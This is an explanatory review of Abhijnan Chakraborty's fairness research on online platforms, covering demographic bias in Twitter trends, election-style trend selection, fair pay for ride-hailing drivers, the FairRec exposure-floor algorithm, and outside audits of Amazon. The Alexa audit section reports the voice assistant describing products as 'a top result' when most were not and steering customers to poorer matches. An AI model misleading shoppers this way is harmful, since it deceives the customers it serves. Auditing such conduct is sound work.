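# Abhijnan Chakraborty's research on fairness in recommender systems and online platforms

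## From biased trending topics to fairness for drivers and riders, 2017 to 2019

Abhijnan Chakraborty is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur who studies how online platforms distribute attention and income. He took his doctorate there under Niloy Ganguly of IIT Kharagpur and Krishna Gummadi of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. He then was a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck institute for two and a half years and taught at IIT Delhi before returning to Kharagpur as an assistant professor. He also heads the Max Planck Partner Group on Responsible AI. Much of his work follows a method he describes on his own page. He collects large-scale data from a live online system, looks for cause for concern, then designs a mechanism that removes or reduces the problem. Nearly all of his papers are joint work, and students led many of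 them.

Much of this research concerns two-sided platforms, online services that connect people who offer something with people who want it. Chakraborty's lecture slides, *Fairness in Two-Sided Platforms*, list Amazon, Uber and Spotify among the examples. The sellers, drivers and artists are the producers, and the shoppers, passengers and listeners are the customers. A shopping platform typically estimates how much each customer would like each product, which is called a relevance score. It then shows each customer the k products with the highest scores, which is called top-k recommendation.

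Suppose three shops sell nearly identical phone covers, and a platform scores their relevance at 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 for each of 1,000 customers. If the platform recommends one shop to each customer, all 1,000 see the first shop and nobody sees the other two. The attention a producer gets from recommendations is its exposure, and here a difference of one or two hundredths in relevance gives the first shop all of it. Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) later built an algorithm to limit this effect in *FairRec*.

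The phone covers are an example of individual unfairness, because individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people or producers. Group fairness compares groups, such as shops owned by women and shops owned by men. A platform could meet the group standard but still be unfair to individual shops if it split exposure evenly between those two groups and gave each group's share to a single shop.

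### Who pushes a topic into the trends

Twitter showed everyone in a region the same top-k list of trending topics, which were hashtags and phrases chosen because their use had suddenly jumped. A place on the list gave the people behind a topic a much larger audience. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) studied who those people were, defining the promoters of a trend as the users who posted on it before Twitter listed it.

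From July to September 2016, Chakraborty and his colleagues collected Twitter's 1% random sample of tweets, more than 340 million in all, and recorded the list of US trends every five minutes. Twitter profiles don't list gender, race or age, so the researchers ran profile photographs through Face++, a face-recognition service, and kept only users whose photograph showed exactly one face. That left about 1.7 million people in the United States. To check the results, three volunteers labelled 100 of the photographs. Face++ agreed with the majority of volunteers on gender in 88% of cases, on race in 79% and on age group in 68%, or 83% allowing for the service's own margin of error. Face++ had no category for Hispanic users.

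The team knew the demographics of at least 100 promoters for each of 1,430 trending hashtags. It compared each hashtag's promoters with the whole Twitter sample, using Fisher's exact test at the 5% level. The gender mix differed significantly for 61% of the trends, the age mix for 77% and the racial mix for 80%. The figure was 88% for all three attributes taken together. Chance alone would produce about 5%, and random labelling errors would tend to reduce such differences more than create them, so the basic finding looks solid.

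Many of the lopsided trends were not necessarily unfair, because they concerned things that mainly interest one group, such as a Korean pop singer or a wrestling match. The more worrying result was that some groups were under-represented across many trends. The researchers borrowed a rule of thumb from US employment law and counted a group as under-represented when its share of promoters fell below 80% of its share of users. By that measure, women were under-represented more often than men, although they made up 53% of the sample. Black women were under-represented most often of all the combinations of race and gender, and when age was added, middle-aged black women were under-represented most often.

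That last ranking may reflect chance. Middle-aged black women were probably well under 1% of the sample, so a group of 100 promoters would be expected to include fewer than one of them and would often include none. Small group size does not explain the result for black women as a whole, because black men were a slightly smaller group and were underrepresented less often.

After a topic began trending, the users who took it up were demographically closer to Twitter's overall population than its promoters had been. The trending list therefore carried topics from narrow groups to a wider public. The team first responded by making trends more transparent, through a public website that showed the demographics behind any US trend.

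### Choosing trends by election

In *Equality of Voice*, Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues (2018) then proposed a remedy for the selection itself, which was to treat each update of a trending list as an election with several winners. Hashtags are the candidates and posts are the votes. Twitter's trending lists in July 2017 did poorly as elections. On average, 0.052% of the 15 million users in the data took part in any one cycle, and only 35% of those participants cast exactly one vote. At least 3,000 hashtags competed, and most trends had the support of less than 0.001% of users.

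Chakraborty and his co-authors set three requirements. Equality of voice means that each person gets one vote, including the silent majority. Proportional representation means that a large enough block of users who prefer the same set of items gets a number of places in proportion to its size. Anti-plurality means that no item most users dislike should win.

Their toy example has 100 voters choosing among five items for two places. Items A1 and A2 belong to one category, B1 and B2 to another, and X is an extreme item that 22 voters rank first and the other 78 rank last. A1 gets 30 first choices, A2 gets 9, B1 gets 20, B2 gets 19 and X gets 22. If the two items with the most first choices win, A1 and X take the places, because the B voters split their support. Counting raw posts is even worse. If the 22 supporters of X each posted two extreme hashtags twice, while everyone else posted once,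 those hashtags would get 44 votes each and take both places.

The authors chose the single transferable vote (STV), an existing method in which every voter ranks all the candidates. To win, an item must reach a quota, which is the number of voters divided by one more than the number of places, rounded down, plus one. Here, 100 divided by 3 rounds down to 33, so the quota is 34 votes. When an item reaches the quota, its surplus votes move to those voters' next choices. If no item reaches it, the item with the fewest votes is eliminated and all its votes move on in the same way. The count repeats until the places are full.

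| Item | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 39, wins | | |
| A2 | 9, drops out | | | |
| B1 | 20 | 20 | 20, drops out | |
| B2 | 19 | 19 | 24 | 44, wins |
| X | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

The nine votes for A2 go to those voters' second choice, A1, which then has 39. A1's five surplus votes go to B2, then B1 drops out and its 20 votes also go to B2. X never gains a vote. However, this protection weakens as the list gets longer. With four places in this example, the quota would be 21, and X would win a place in the first round even though 78 voters oppose it. For a list of ten, an item needs votes from about one eleventh of all voters. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that, on a site the size of Twitter, reaching that share would still take an enormous number of fake accounts.

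Users could not be expected to rank a thousand hashtags every 15 minutes, so the researchers inferred the rankings. For Twitter, they guessed each user's interests from the topical experts the user followed, and each hashtag's topic from the experts who posted it. They then ranked hashtags by how well the two matched, putting any that the user had posted at the top. As a check, ten volunteers ranked hashtags by hand, and the average rank correlation with the inferred order was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers report 0.32 for random orderings, which is oddly high, since these should average about zero.

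The test used 1,000 candidate hashtags per cycle and the inferred rankings of 300,000 users. A user counted as satisfied if at least one of their ten highest-ranked hashtags made the list. STV satisfied more than 70% of users, while Twitter's actual trends and the methods that counted only active users satisfied fewer than half. Hashtags chosen by raw post counts were among the least-liked tenth for 25% of users on average, compared with about 5% for Twitter's trends and almost none for STV. The simpler counts also selected some extremist and spam hashtags that over 90% of users disliked, which STV never did. STV reduced women's under-representation among the people using the chosen hashtags to about the level of men's, although it used no demographic data. Results on satisfaction and dislike were similar for the most-read stories of Adresseavisen, a Norwegian newspaper.

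The researchers measured satisfaction using the same inferred rankings that served as ballots, so these results favour any method that uses those rankings. A much simpler rule, which gives the places to the items with the most first choices in everyone's inferred rankings, did about as well as STV on both satisfaction and dislike in the Twitter test. Most of the gain there seems to have come from counting silent users at all, with the transfer of votes adding less. The results therefore depend heavily on guesses about what silent users want, which gives people another way to manipulate the results, through the accounts that the system treats as experts.

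### From attention to income

By the time of the voting paper, Chakraborty had begun working on platforms where people's earnings depend on exposure. In *Fair Sharing for Sharing Economy Platforms*, a four-page workshop paper without experiments, Chakraborty, Biega and colleagues (2017) argued that Uber, Airbnb and similar companies design their matching around customers, which disadvantages producers. Their main idea was to judge fairness by the total benefits over time rather than by each match, so a driver who gets a poor job today can get a better one tomorrow.

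The simplest version, parity, gives every producer the same total, for instance by taking turns. This doesn't work when customers need different things, such as when a passenger has asked for a large car and the next driver in turn has a hatchback. Chakraborty and his co-authors therefore proposed a proportional version, which compares each producer's actual benefit with a deserved one. If a job worth 100 rupees goes to another driver, a driver whose relevance for that passenger was 0.8 gains 80 rupees of deserved benefit, and a driver with the wrong kind of car gains nothing. The platform is fair if actual benefit is proportional to deserved benefit for every producer over time. To achieve this, it can give each producer a priority of 1 minus actual benefit divided by deserved benefit, and prefer relevant producers with high priority. A driver who has received 200 rupees out of a deserved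 800 has priority 0.75 and goes ahead of an equally relevant driver who has received 600 out of 800, whose priority is 0.25. The scheme resembles the way computers share a processor among tasks, and the co-authors suggested that a layered form of it could add group fairness.

In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to real data from an app-based taxi company in a large Asian city, covering 231,268 jobs and 1,462 drivers over one month in 2016. The company sent the nearest free taxi to each passenger. Only about 20% of the drivers' capacity was in use, and income was very uneven. The lower-earning half of the drivers made 28% of the money, the top fifth made 40%, and the bottom tenth made almost nothing.

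The study measures a driver's income in kilometres, as the length of the paid trip minus the distance driven to the pickup. A customer's loss is the pickup distance, which stands in for waiting time. Sühr and colleagues define fair income in two ways. Under parity, all drivers earn the same total. Under proportional fairness, all drivers earn the same amount per hour active on the platform. The later work on food delivery uses related standards.

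An obvious way to equalise income is to let the worst-off driver choose first. The authors' alternative solves an optimisation problem in every 90-second round, choosing the matches that minimise

λ × (inequality among drivers) + (1 − λ) × (inequality among customers).

The weight λ runs from 0, where only customers' equality counts, to 1, where only drivers' equality counts. Standard measures of inequality are too hard to optimise directly, so the driver term adds up how far each driver's income would remain below the highest income so far. The customer term is meant to work the same way, but the data did not identify passengers. Every request is therefore treated as coming from a new person, which reduces the term to the pickup distance. In practice, the formula trades drivers' equality against customers' waiting.

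The table gives the results after 30 days. Inequality is the generalised entropy index, which is zero when all incomes are equal.

| Matching rule | Drivers' total income | Inequality of total income | Inequality of income per active hour | Total pickup distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver first | baseline | 0.137 | 0.083 | baseline |
| Worst-off driver first | −41.2% | 0.001 | 0.066 | +190.1% |
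| Worst-off per hour first | −41.9% | 0.042 | 0.003 | +193.5% |
| Optimise total income, λ = 1 | +0.3% | 0.119 | 0.078 | −1.3% |
| Optimise hourly income, λ = 0.5 | +1.0% | 0.133 | 0.083 | −4.4% |
| Optimise hourly income, λ = 1 | −2.7% | 0.369 | 0.453 | +12.8% |

Giving priority to the worst-off driver makes drivers' total incomes nearly equal but leaves both drivers and passengers much worse off. Drivers cross the city for their jobs, passengers wait far longer, and drivers who work long hours earn less per hour than those who work short ones. The optimised versions avoid that damage but reduce inequality only slightly. The best of them cuts inequality of total income by 13%, and the balanced hourly version cuts inequality of hourly income by less than 1%.

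The small gains in income and pickup distance also don't show that fairness has no downside, because setting λ to 0, which ignores equality among drivers, gave slightly larger gains on both. Sühr and colleagues attribute the shorter pickups to where drivers happened to end up in this data. The last row shows a problem with how the definition was turned into code. When a driver with a very high hourly income went offline, that income remained the target, so the formula kept favouring newcomers who could approach it over drivers who had already worked long hours. Sühr and colleagues suggest taking the target only from drivers who are currently available.

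These results all come from simulations with fixed ride times and drivers who never refuse a job. A more basic objection is that equal income per hour treats an hour online as the same contribution from everyone, whatever the driver's effort, location or skill. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, a study of more than a million US Uber drivers, gives this objection some support. It found that men earned roughly 7% more than women and traced the whole gap to experience on the platform, choice of where to drive, and driving speed. Two of its five authors worked for Uber and a third, John List, was the company's chief economist, as Fortune (2018) reported.

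Sühr and colleagues assume, without testing it, that drivers' abilities are mostly alike, so skill can hardly justify such large differences in income. In their data, which cover one company for one month, they also found no connection between a driver's location and the supply of jobs. A driver in that city therefore could not have earned more just by moving. The Uber study does not refute them, because it accounts for a gap between two averages and does little to explain why some individual drivers earn almost nothing.

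In his lecture slides, Chakraborty allows for a compromise in which drivers with similar car types or ratings should earn similar amounts over time. That would meet part of the objection, but it would also let in any prejudice in passengers' ratings, a danger the 2017 workshop paper had already raised. He thinks law and social norms, not algorithm designers, should determine which differences count. He sees the designer's job as making the chosen standard measurable and building a system that meets it.

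## FairRec: a minimum of exposure for every producer, 2020 to 2022

The ride-hailing study tried to even out drivers' incomes, but the methods that didn't make passengers worse off changed those incomes very little. For platforms that recommend products, Patro and colleagues designed FairRec, an algorithm that aims instead to give every producer a minimum of exposure and to share any resulting loss in recommendation quality fairly among customers.

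Chakraborty and his co-authors first measured how unequal exposure was. They used data from Google Local, which finds nearby businesses on Google Maps, covering 11,172 customers in New York, 855 businesses in and around Manhattan, and 25,686 reviews. They scored a business's relevance to a customer both by dividing its average rating by its distance from the customer and by using a standard model that learns customers' tastes from past ratings. They used the same kind of model on data for 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists from the music site Last.fm.

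The researchers then simulated a top-20 list for every customer. If exposure were equal, the less exposed half of the producers would get 50% of it. That half got 32% with ratings and distance, 5% with the learned Google scores and 11% on Last.fm. Researchers call this pattern popularity bias, because most of the recommendations go to products that are already popular.

A simple way to remove the inequality is to recommend whichever products have had the least exposure so far. In the simulations this made exposure almost equal, but it didn't account for what customers wanted, so their recommendations were much less relevant than top-k lists. Some customers lost far more relevance than others.

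Patro and colleagues therefore proposed guaranteeing every producer a minimum level of exposure, which they compare to a minimum wage. Studies have found that a minimum wage reduces inequality, though it does not make incomes equal. A minimum level of exposure also leaves producers a reason to improve, which fully equal exposure might not. Chakraborty later worked on wage guarantees for delivery workers.

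### The floor and the limit on envy

The size of the floor comes from the theory of fair division. If each of m customers gets a list of k products, a platform has mk places to divide among n producers. The most places it can guarantee every producer is mk/n, rounded down, which is called the maximin share (MMS). With lists of 20, the MMS is 261 customers for each business on Google Local but only two listeners for each artist on Last.fm. A platform can choose a lower floor by multiplying mk/n by a number α between 0 and 1 before rounding.

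Ideally, no customer would prefer another customer's list to their own. This is often impossible with goods that cannot be split, such as a single item that two people want. FairRec aims for a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), which allows a customer to prefer someone else's list only if removing one item from that list would end the preference.

The algorithm has two phases. In the first, it makes as many copies of each product as the floor requires. Customers take turns in a fixed, arbitrary order, and on each turn the customer gets the most relevant product that still has copies and is not already on their list. The phase ends when the copies run out, or when the next customer already has every product that remains. In the second phase, the copies are unlimited, and the turns continue from the next customer until everyone has k products.

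Suppose three customers all value products A, B, C and D at 10, 8, 3 and 1, and each gets a list of two. Top-k recommendation gives everyone A and B, worth 18 to each customer, and nobody sees C or D. The three lists have six places for four products, so FairRec guarantees each product at least one place.

| Customer | First phase | Second phase | Value of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then D | nothing | 11 |
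| 2 | B | A | 18 |
| 3 | C | A | 13 |

Every product now reaches somebody, and EF1 holds. Customer 1 would prefer customer 2's list, but without A that list is worth only 8, less than customer 1's 11. The customers have identical tastes, yet customer 1 loses 7 points, customer 3 loses 5 and customer 2 loses none. Going first was a disadvantage here, because only D was left when customer 1's second turn came. EF1 does little to limit such differences when one product is worth much more than the others.

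The example also contradicts a step in the printed proof of EF1, which claims that no customer prefers another's second-phase products to their own, since everyone can then take their favourite. In the example, customer 1 gets nothing in the second phase, while customers 2 and 3 each get A, which customer 1 values at 10. The final lists still satisfy EF1, but the proof does not show that they always will. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (Biswas, Patro and colleagues, 2022), the extended version of the paper, repeats the step.

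If the first phase stops early, up to k producers may miss the full floor, because the products that still have copies are all on one customer's list. Each has still reached at least one customer. With 855 businesses and lists of 20, at least 835 get the full floor. Under the stronger bound in the extended paper, fewer than α times k producers fall short, which is fewer than ten when α is 0.5.

The guarantee of at least one customer also fails if α is so low that the floor rounds down to zero. The first phase then does nothing, and the result is plain top-k. On Last.fm, this happened at every setting of α up to 0.4.

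### What the floor costs

In the tests, FairRec gave nearly all producers at least the minimum exposure. Compared with top-k, the average loss was at most about 20% of a producer's exposure. That average counts producers who gained exposure as having lost nothing, and the most popular producers lost more than the average.

Those losses can be large because the full floor, with α at 1, uses up almost all the exposure. On Google Local, guaranteeing 261 places to each of the 855 businesses fills 223,155 of the 223,440 places. This is close to the equal exposure that Patro and colleagues had warned could be too harsh, so the comparison with a minimum wage fits only lower values of α. With the learned Google scores, the more exposed half of the businesses started with 95% of the exposure and would lose nearly half of it under nearly equal shares.

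With relevance scored from ratings and distance and α set to 0.5, customers kept on average 98.3% of the relevance of top-k lists. Raising α made exposure more equal, but popular producers lost more exposure and customers lost slightly more relevance. FairRec did better for both producers and customers than filling half of each list by relevance and the other half at random.

Exposure floors may reduce customers' utility more in other settings. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, tested such floors on Amazon reviews, film ratings and synthetic data, using general optimisation methods rather than FairRec. When each customer got one recommendation, even the highest possible floor barely reduced customers' utility. With ten recommendations, it reduced their average utility by 15% to 25%.

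They suggest that how much recommendations worsen for customers depends on how much tastes differ. If tastes vary, a platform can usually find enough customers who rank a given producer near the top. If most people want the same few producers, it soon runs out of customers who rank the others highly, and longer lists make the shortage worse. Google Local with distance scores may therefore have been a favourable test for FairRec, since people in different places have different businesses nearby. In simulated sales, Seputis and colleagues also found that moderate exposure minimums could increase the share of stock sold, because popular products sold out less quickly.

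Biswas and colleagues tried to improve the result for customers with a variant called FairRecPlus. After each round, the algorithm checks for circles of envy. If customer 1 prefers customer 2's products, customer 2 prefers customer 3's and customer 3 prefers customer 1's, all three can gain by each taking the products they prefer. The algorithm then reorders the turns to balance the remaining envy.

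FairRecPlus reduced average envy, but in the test with ratings and distance it raised average utility only from 98.34% to 98.41%. Its worst-case running time grows with the fourth power of the number of customers, while FairRec's grows linearly. For the 11,172 Google Local customers, the worst-case bound is more than a billion times larger than FairRec's, although real running times could be much closer. So small a gain would rarely justify the risk of a much longer running time on a large platform.

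### Changing the system gradually

Switching a platform from top-k to FairRec overnight would itself disrupt producers. Patro, Chakraborty and colleagues had studied sudden changes in a 2019 paper, *Incremental Fairness in Two-Sided Market Platforms*, presented at a conference in 2020. They simulated three ordinary updates: switching to a better model, adding another year of ratings, and adding distance to scores that had been based only on ratings. Exposure changed by more than 100% for between 69% and almost 99% of items, depending on the update.

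The highest figure partly reflects an extreme starting point. Before the update, the Google Local scores were the same for every customer, so everyone would have seen much the same ten businesses, and nearly all the others started with no exposure.

The proposed remedy spreads an update over ten steps. Each time a customer arrives, the system chooses a list that keeps producers' exposure close to the target for that step. The list must also meet a minimum level of relevance to the customer, which rises with each step. In the best version, the largest step made up 11% to 13% of the whole change, compared with 16% to 21% when each step moved more customers to the new system. Gradual change gives producers time to adjust, but it lets those who did well under the old system keep their advantage for longer.

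### Merit or a guarantee

FairRec's standard guarantee gives an excellent restaurant the same minimum exposure as a poor one. The main alternative gives producers exposure in proportion to their relevance, much as the 2017 workshop paper proposed for drivers' pay. On that view, a guaranteed minimum shifts attention from producers who have earned it to others who have not.

Biswas and colleagues reply that platforms can only estimate relevance. These estimates are noisy and may already favour popular producers, so exposure in proportion to them could repeat the inequality it was supposed to correct. This is a serious concern for the Google Local data, which has little more than two reviews per customer.

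They also show that a floor can vary with merit. In one test, a business with five stars got the full floor, while one with 3.2 stars got 60% of it. FairRec met all the floors with little loss to customers. This addresses the complaint about equal treatment, but it again relies on scores that may be biased.

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) proved another problem with proportional exposure in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, which is that pursuing it can sometimes make customers worse off and exposure more unequal at the same time. Their method maximises a total in which each extra unit of benefit counts for less the more someone already has. If the total is a sum of square roots, for example, going from 1 viewer to 4 adds 1 point, while going from 100 to 103 adds about 0.15. The method sets neither a minimum nor a proportional target for exposure.

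To judge the result, Do and colleagues rank the people on each side from worst-off to best-off and plot the running total of their benefits, called a generalised Lorenz curve. They count a set of rankings as unfair if another set would raise one side's curve somewhere without lowering either side's curve anywhere. Their method never produces rankings that are unfair in this sense. It takes the whole distribution into account, whereas FairRec's guarantee doesn't cover how exposure is shared above the minimum. The platform must still decide how much weight to give producers and how strongly to favour the worst-off.

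A moderate minimum of exposure seems a reasonable compromise when relevance scores are unreliable, because it protects producers from errors in the scores and leaves the remaining recommendation slots to be filled by relevance. Proportional exposure is easier to justify when a platform has good evidence of quality that does not simply reflect past popularity.

### List positions, large sellers and live requests

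FairRec treats the first and the twentieth place on a list as equally valuable, but customers pay most attention to the top. If a platform sorts FairRec's lists by relevance, products included only to meet the exposure minimum will tend to sit at the bottom, so a producer could receive its guaranteed exposure and get almost no attention. Patro and colleagues acknowledged this simplification and left the effect of position for future work.

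Wu, Cao and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *TFROM*, an algorithm that gives the first position in a list a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of about 0.29. It fills the lists one position at a time and skips any producer whose exposure would rise above its fair share. It also handles producers with many products, while FairRec treats each product as a separate producer. Biswas and colleagues suggest that a seller's exposure could be proportional to the number of products it lists, but they leave open the use of other rules.

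Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on flight bookings from the travel company Ctrip and on Google and Amazon data. FairRec kept recommendations relevant but did poorly on fairness between producers. The comparison used TFROM's own measures, which weight exposure by position, so it favoured TFROM to some extent. The Amazon dataset also did not identify the real sellers, so the researchers created artificial ones by grouping products at random.

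FairRec is also limited by computing all lists at once. Patro and colleagues say this suits promotions sent by email or app notification. They say a live service could run the algorithm only for currently active customers, but did not test this. TFROM has a separate version that handles customers as they arrive and balances exposure over time.

*CPFair* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo, 2022) balances groups instead, narrowing the gaps between popular and less popular products and between active and less active users. Narrowing both gaps slightly increased average accuracy across the experiments, from 0.2832 to 0.2868 on a standard scale. Unlike FairRec's guaranteed minimum, a group target can still leave individual producers with no exposure.

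Newer work has not settled the question of position. Seputis and colleagues also treat all positions as equal. One obstacle is that most public datasets record ratings or purchases, not what the platform displayed. *FARE* (2026), which proposes a method for recommending financial content, discusses two public datasets that do record what users saw, but only one of them keeps the order of display.

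### Exposure and income

The case for FairRec assumes that exposure brings income. Patro later questioned this assumption with a different group of co-authors in *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022), which points out that the same exposure can be worth very different amounts. A restaurant gains more from a recommendation to nearby customers at mealtimes than from one to distant customers in the afternoon. If customers discriminate against some sellers, equal exposure will still produce unequal sales.

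Exposure also has effects beyond a single list. Early sales can raise a product's relevance score, which brings more exposure and more sales. Attention can also pass from one product to another through lists of similar items, a problem that Chakraborty and others addressed in FaiRIR. These effects give some support for guaranteeing minimum exposure, because a small producer that gets no early exposure may not survive. They also mean that equal exposure today may not remove an earlier advantage.

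The *Fair ranking* review also warns that producers may create duplicate profiles or products to exploit a fairness rule. FairRec looks vulnerable to this because it guarantees each listing a minimum exposure. A Google Local business that listed itself twice could get almost twice the guaranteed exposure, leaving less for honest competitors. A platform would need to verify who its producers are before offering such a guarantee.

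Patro and colleagues also argue that low exposure drives producers away, which eventually leaves customers with less choice, but they did not test this. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), a study of matching platforms, argues that fair exposure keeps people active only if the fairness target happens to match what they need in order to stay. A platform mainly worried about losing producers would do better to measure who leaves and why.

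All of FairRec's published results come from simulations on existing datasets. Patro and colleagues released the code, but neither FairRec paper reports a live trial. None of the later studies discussed here names a platform that has used the algorithm.

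## Audits of Amazon's recommendations and search, 2021 to 2024

Separately from FairRec, Chakraborty and his co-authors examined from the outside how Amazon treats its sellers. Abhisek Dash, who began this work at IIT Kharagpur, is the first author of all six resulting papers.

Amazon decides which products its customers see, and it also competes with the other sellers on its site. In 2019 it told the US Congress that it offered about 158,000 private label products, sold under its own brands such as AmazonBasics. It also sells advertising space on its pages. A battery maker that buys ads there, for example, is buying them from a competitor that may know its bids and can keep ad space for itself.

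Outsiders can't read Amazon's code, but they can audit the site. They use a program to visit many pages and record what Amazon shows, then look for patterns. Benchmarks are hard to find because nobody knows what a neutral Amazon would show. Dash and his co-authors mostly compared one part of Amazon with another, or Amazon's choices with those of survey respondents.

### Batteries and backpacks

Product pages on Amazon's Indian site carried both sponsored recommendations, which were ads, and ordinary ones, which were based on browsing behaviour and headed "customers who viewed this item also viewed". In *When the Umpire is also a Player*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) collected both kinds for 5,352 batteries and 10,775 backpacks, using a program that started from one product and followed recommendations until it found no new products. Amazon's brands accounted for only 17 of the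 batteries and about 1.5% of the backpacks.

The researchers turned each set of recommendations into a network, with an arrow from product A to product B if A's page recommended B. The number of arrows pointing to a product is the number of pages that recommend it. The table gives the averages.

| Products | Ordinary recommendations | Sponsored recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's batteries | 46 | 520 |
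| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |

These averages imply that the 17 Amazon batteries received about 16% of all sponsored battery recommendations, but only about 1% of the ordinary ones. Most rival batteries had no ads, which lowers their average. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) therefore repeated the comparison using only products that appeared in ads. Amazon's batteries still averaged 553 sponsored recommendations, compared with 46 for the others.

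A recommendation on a popular page gives a product more exposure than one on a page that few people visit, so the 2021 audit estimated exposure by simulating a shopper moving through each network. At every step, the shopper follows a recommendation with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to another product, most often a popular one. Recommendations appear seven at a time, and each set gets half the weight of the one before it. A product's exposure is its long-run share of all visits. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, works in much the same way.

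In the network of sponsored recommendations, Amazon's brands had nearly 25% of the exposure among batteries, 160% more than in the ordinary network. Duracell's exposure was 43% higher in the sponsored network, while Panasonic's was about 35% lower. Among backpacks, Amazon's brands had about 5.5% of the exposure.

The researchers also measured how far the ads changed exposure across all products, using

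exposure bias = sum over products of s × log(s / o),

where s is a product's share of exposure in the sponsored network and o is its share in the ordinary one. The result is zero if the shares are identical. If two products have equal shares in the ordinary network but 80% and 20% in the sponsored one, the bias is 0.19, using natural logarithms. It was 2.19 for batteries and 1.27 for backpacks. These are large changes, but the measure does not show who benefited, and some change is inevitable when most products have no ads.

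Dash and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for product ratings, seller ratings, popularity and whether Amazon handled delivery, since better products might deserve more recommendations. With those factors equal, an Amazon battery received about 2.6 times as many ordinary recommendations as a rival and 15 times as many sponsored ones. An Amazon backpack received 17% fewer ordinary recommendations than a rival but twice as many sponsored ones.

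The ads' tilt towards Amazon's brands may only reflect how much those brands advertise. Dash and colleagues respond that these ads compete directly with the ordinary recommendations, and that clicks on ads can later improve a product's ordinary position. These effects explain why the tilt matters, but they don't show that Amazon gave its brands special treatment. The audit could not see what those brands bid, or whether they paid at all. Amazon told Congress that it uses its space according to what customers will find most helpful, and that it gives up advertising fees when it shows its own products instead of ads.

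### What Alexa means by "a top result"

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, usually describes a single product and adds it to the customer's cart. For *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (2022), Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues sent 1,000 shopping requests to an Echo smart speaker in India. They ran each search on Amazon's desktop site at the same moment from the same account. Alexa described its selection as "Amazon's Choice" in 662 cases and as "a top result" in 251.

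In a survey of 100 people, 62% took "a top result" to mean the first search result, and another 33% took it to mean one of the first five. Only 19% of the products that Alexa described this way came first in the desktop results, excluding ads. The paper emphasises the other 81%, but "a top result" does not literally mean "the top result". About 52% of the products were outside the first five, which makes the description wrong even on the looser reading, and 26% were not on the first page.

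Alexa chose the best match according to Amazon's own desktop ranking for only 32% of the 1,000 requests. The researchers took 30 requests where Alexa's choice differed from the desktop result and asked the same 100 people to choose between the two products. The participants preferred the desktop result in 73% of 1,000 comparisons. However, the survey did not show delivery times, and Amazon says that its "Amazon's Choice" products are ready to ship immediately. The researchers also did not test whether Alexa favoured Amazon's own brands, so their results concern misleading explanations and poor matches.

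### Ads above the search results

Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Sponsored is the New Organic*, studied search ads for all brands. They ran 4,800 searches on Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France. In about 85% of searches, at least one ad appeared above the first ordinary result. They reported that nearly 30% of results were ads, but they divided the number of ads by the number of ordinary results instead of by all results. By their totals of 638,000 ads and 2.43 million ordinary results, ads made up 21% of all results.

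The researchers judged an ad's relevance by whether the same product appeared in the ordinary results. With Amazon's default search setting, the share of top ads for products that did not appear in the first three pages of ordinary results ranged from 38% in India to 54% in Germany. Amazon promotes ads as a way for new products to get noticed, but roughly half of the products in these top ads already had at least 1,000 ratings. The median product in the data had between 8 and 57, depending on the country.

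Dash and colleagues compared the prices of products advertised at the top of a page with those of the same number of top ordinary results. They ran 50 popular searches four times in each country. The advertised products cost more on average in 71% of cases in the United States and 81% in Germany, with India and France in between. The researchers report that the advertised products were at least 50% more expensive in over half of cases. Their percentages add up only if they left out the searches where the advertised products were cheaper, and including those searches lowers the figure to about 45%. They also did not adjust for pack size, so some of the more expensive products may have been larger packs.

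The paper's claim that advertised products were usually of lower quality holds only in Germany and France, where the advertised products had lower average ratings in 57% and 60% of cases. In the United States and India, the figures were 44% and 47%. The evidence that ads displace more relevant and cheaper products is therefore stronger than the evidence that they promote lower-quality ones. The paper proposes separating ads from ordinary results, placing them below the first few results, or limiting how far an ad can lift a product above its ordinary rank.

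### Which seller gets the sale

When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon chooses one as the default and shows its offer beside the purchase buttons, in a panel called the Buy Box. More than 80% of Amazon's sales reportedly go through this panel. In *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) recorded 77,438 contests for the Buy Box over two weeks in the same four countries. Indian investment rules barred Amazon from selling directly, so for India the researchers counted Cloudtail and Appario, two sellers in which Amazon held stakes, as Amazon.

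| Country | Contests recorded | Amazon's win rate when it competed | Amazon's wins without the lowest price | Survey choices for Amazon | Amazon's win rate for surveyed products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20,553 | 88% | 29% | 54% | 90% |
| United States | 12,864 | 86% | 26% | 21% | 92% |
| Germany | 14,784 | 85% | 14% | 20% | 74% |
| France | 29,237 | 80% | 12% | 28% | 83% |

Customers may have good reasons to pay more, such as faster delivery or trust in the seller, so the researchers asked 50 people in each country to choose among four offers for each of 15 products. Amazon's offer was the first choice in 31% of the 3,000 answers, although Amazon won the Buy Box for those products more than 80% of the time.

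This gap exaggerates the problem. The researchers picked only products for which Amazon had won the Buy Box without offering the lowest price, so the survey does not represent its wins in general. The Buy Box also has room for just one default seller. If 54% of customers prefer one offer, the average in India, it is sensible to show that offer every time, even though 46% would choose differently. The American and German results are more worrying because respondents had four offers and chose Amazon's only about a fifth of the time, so a rival was probably more popular for many of the products.

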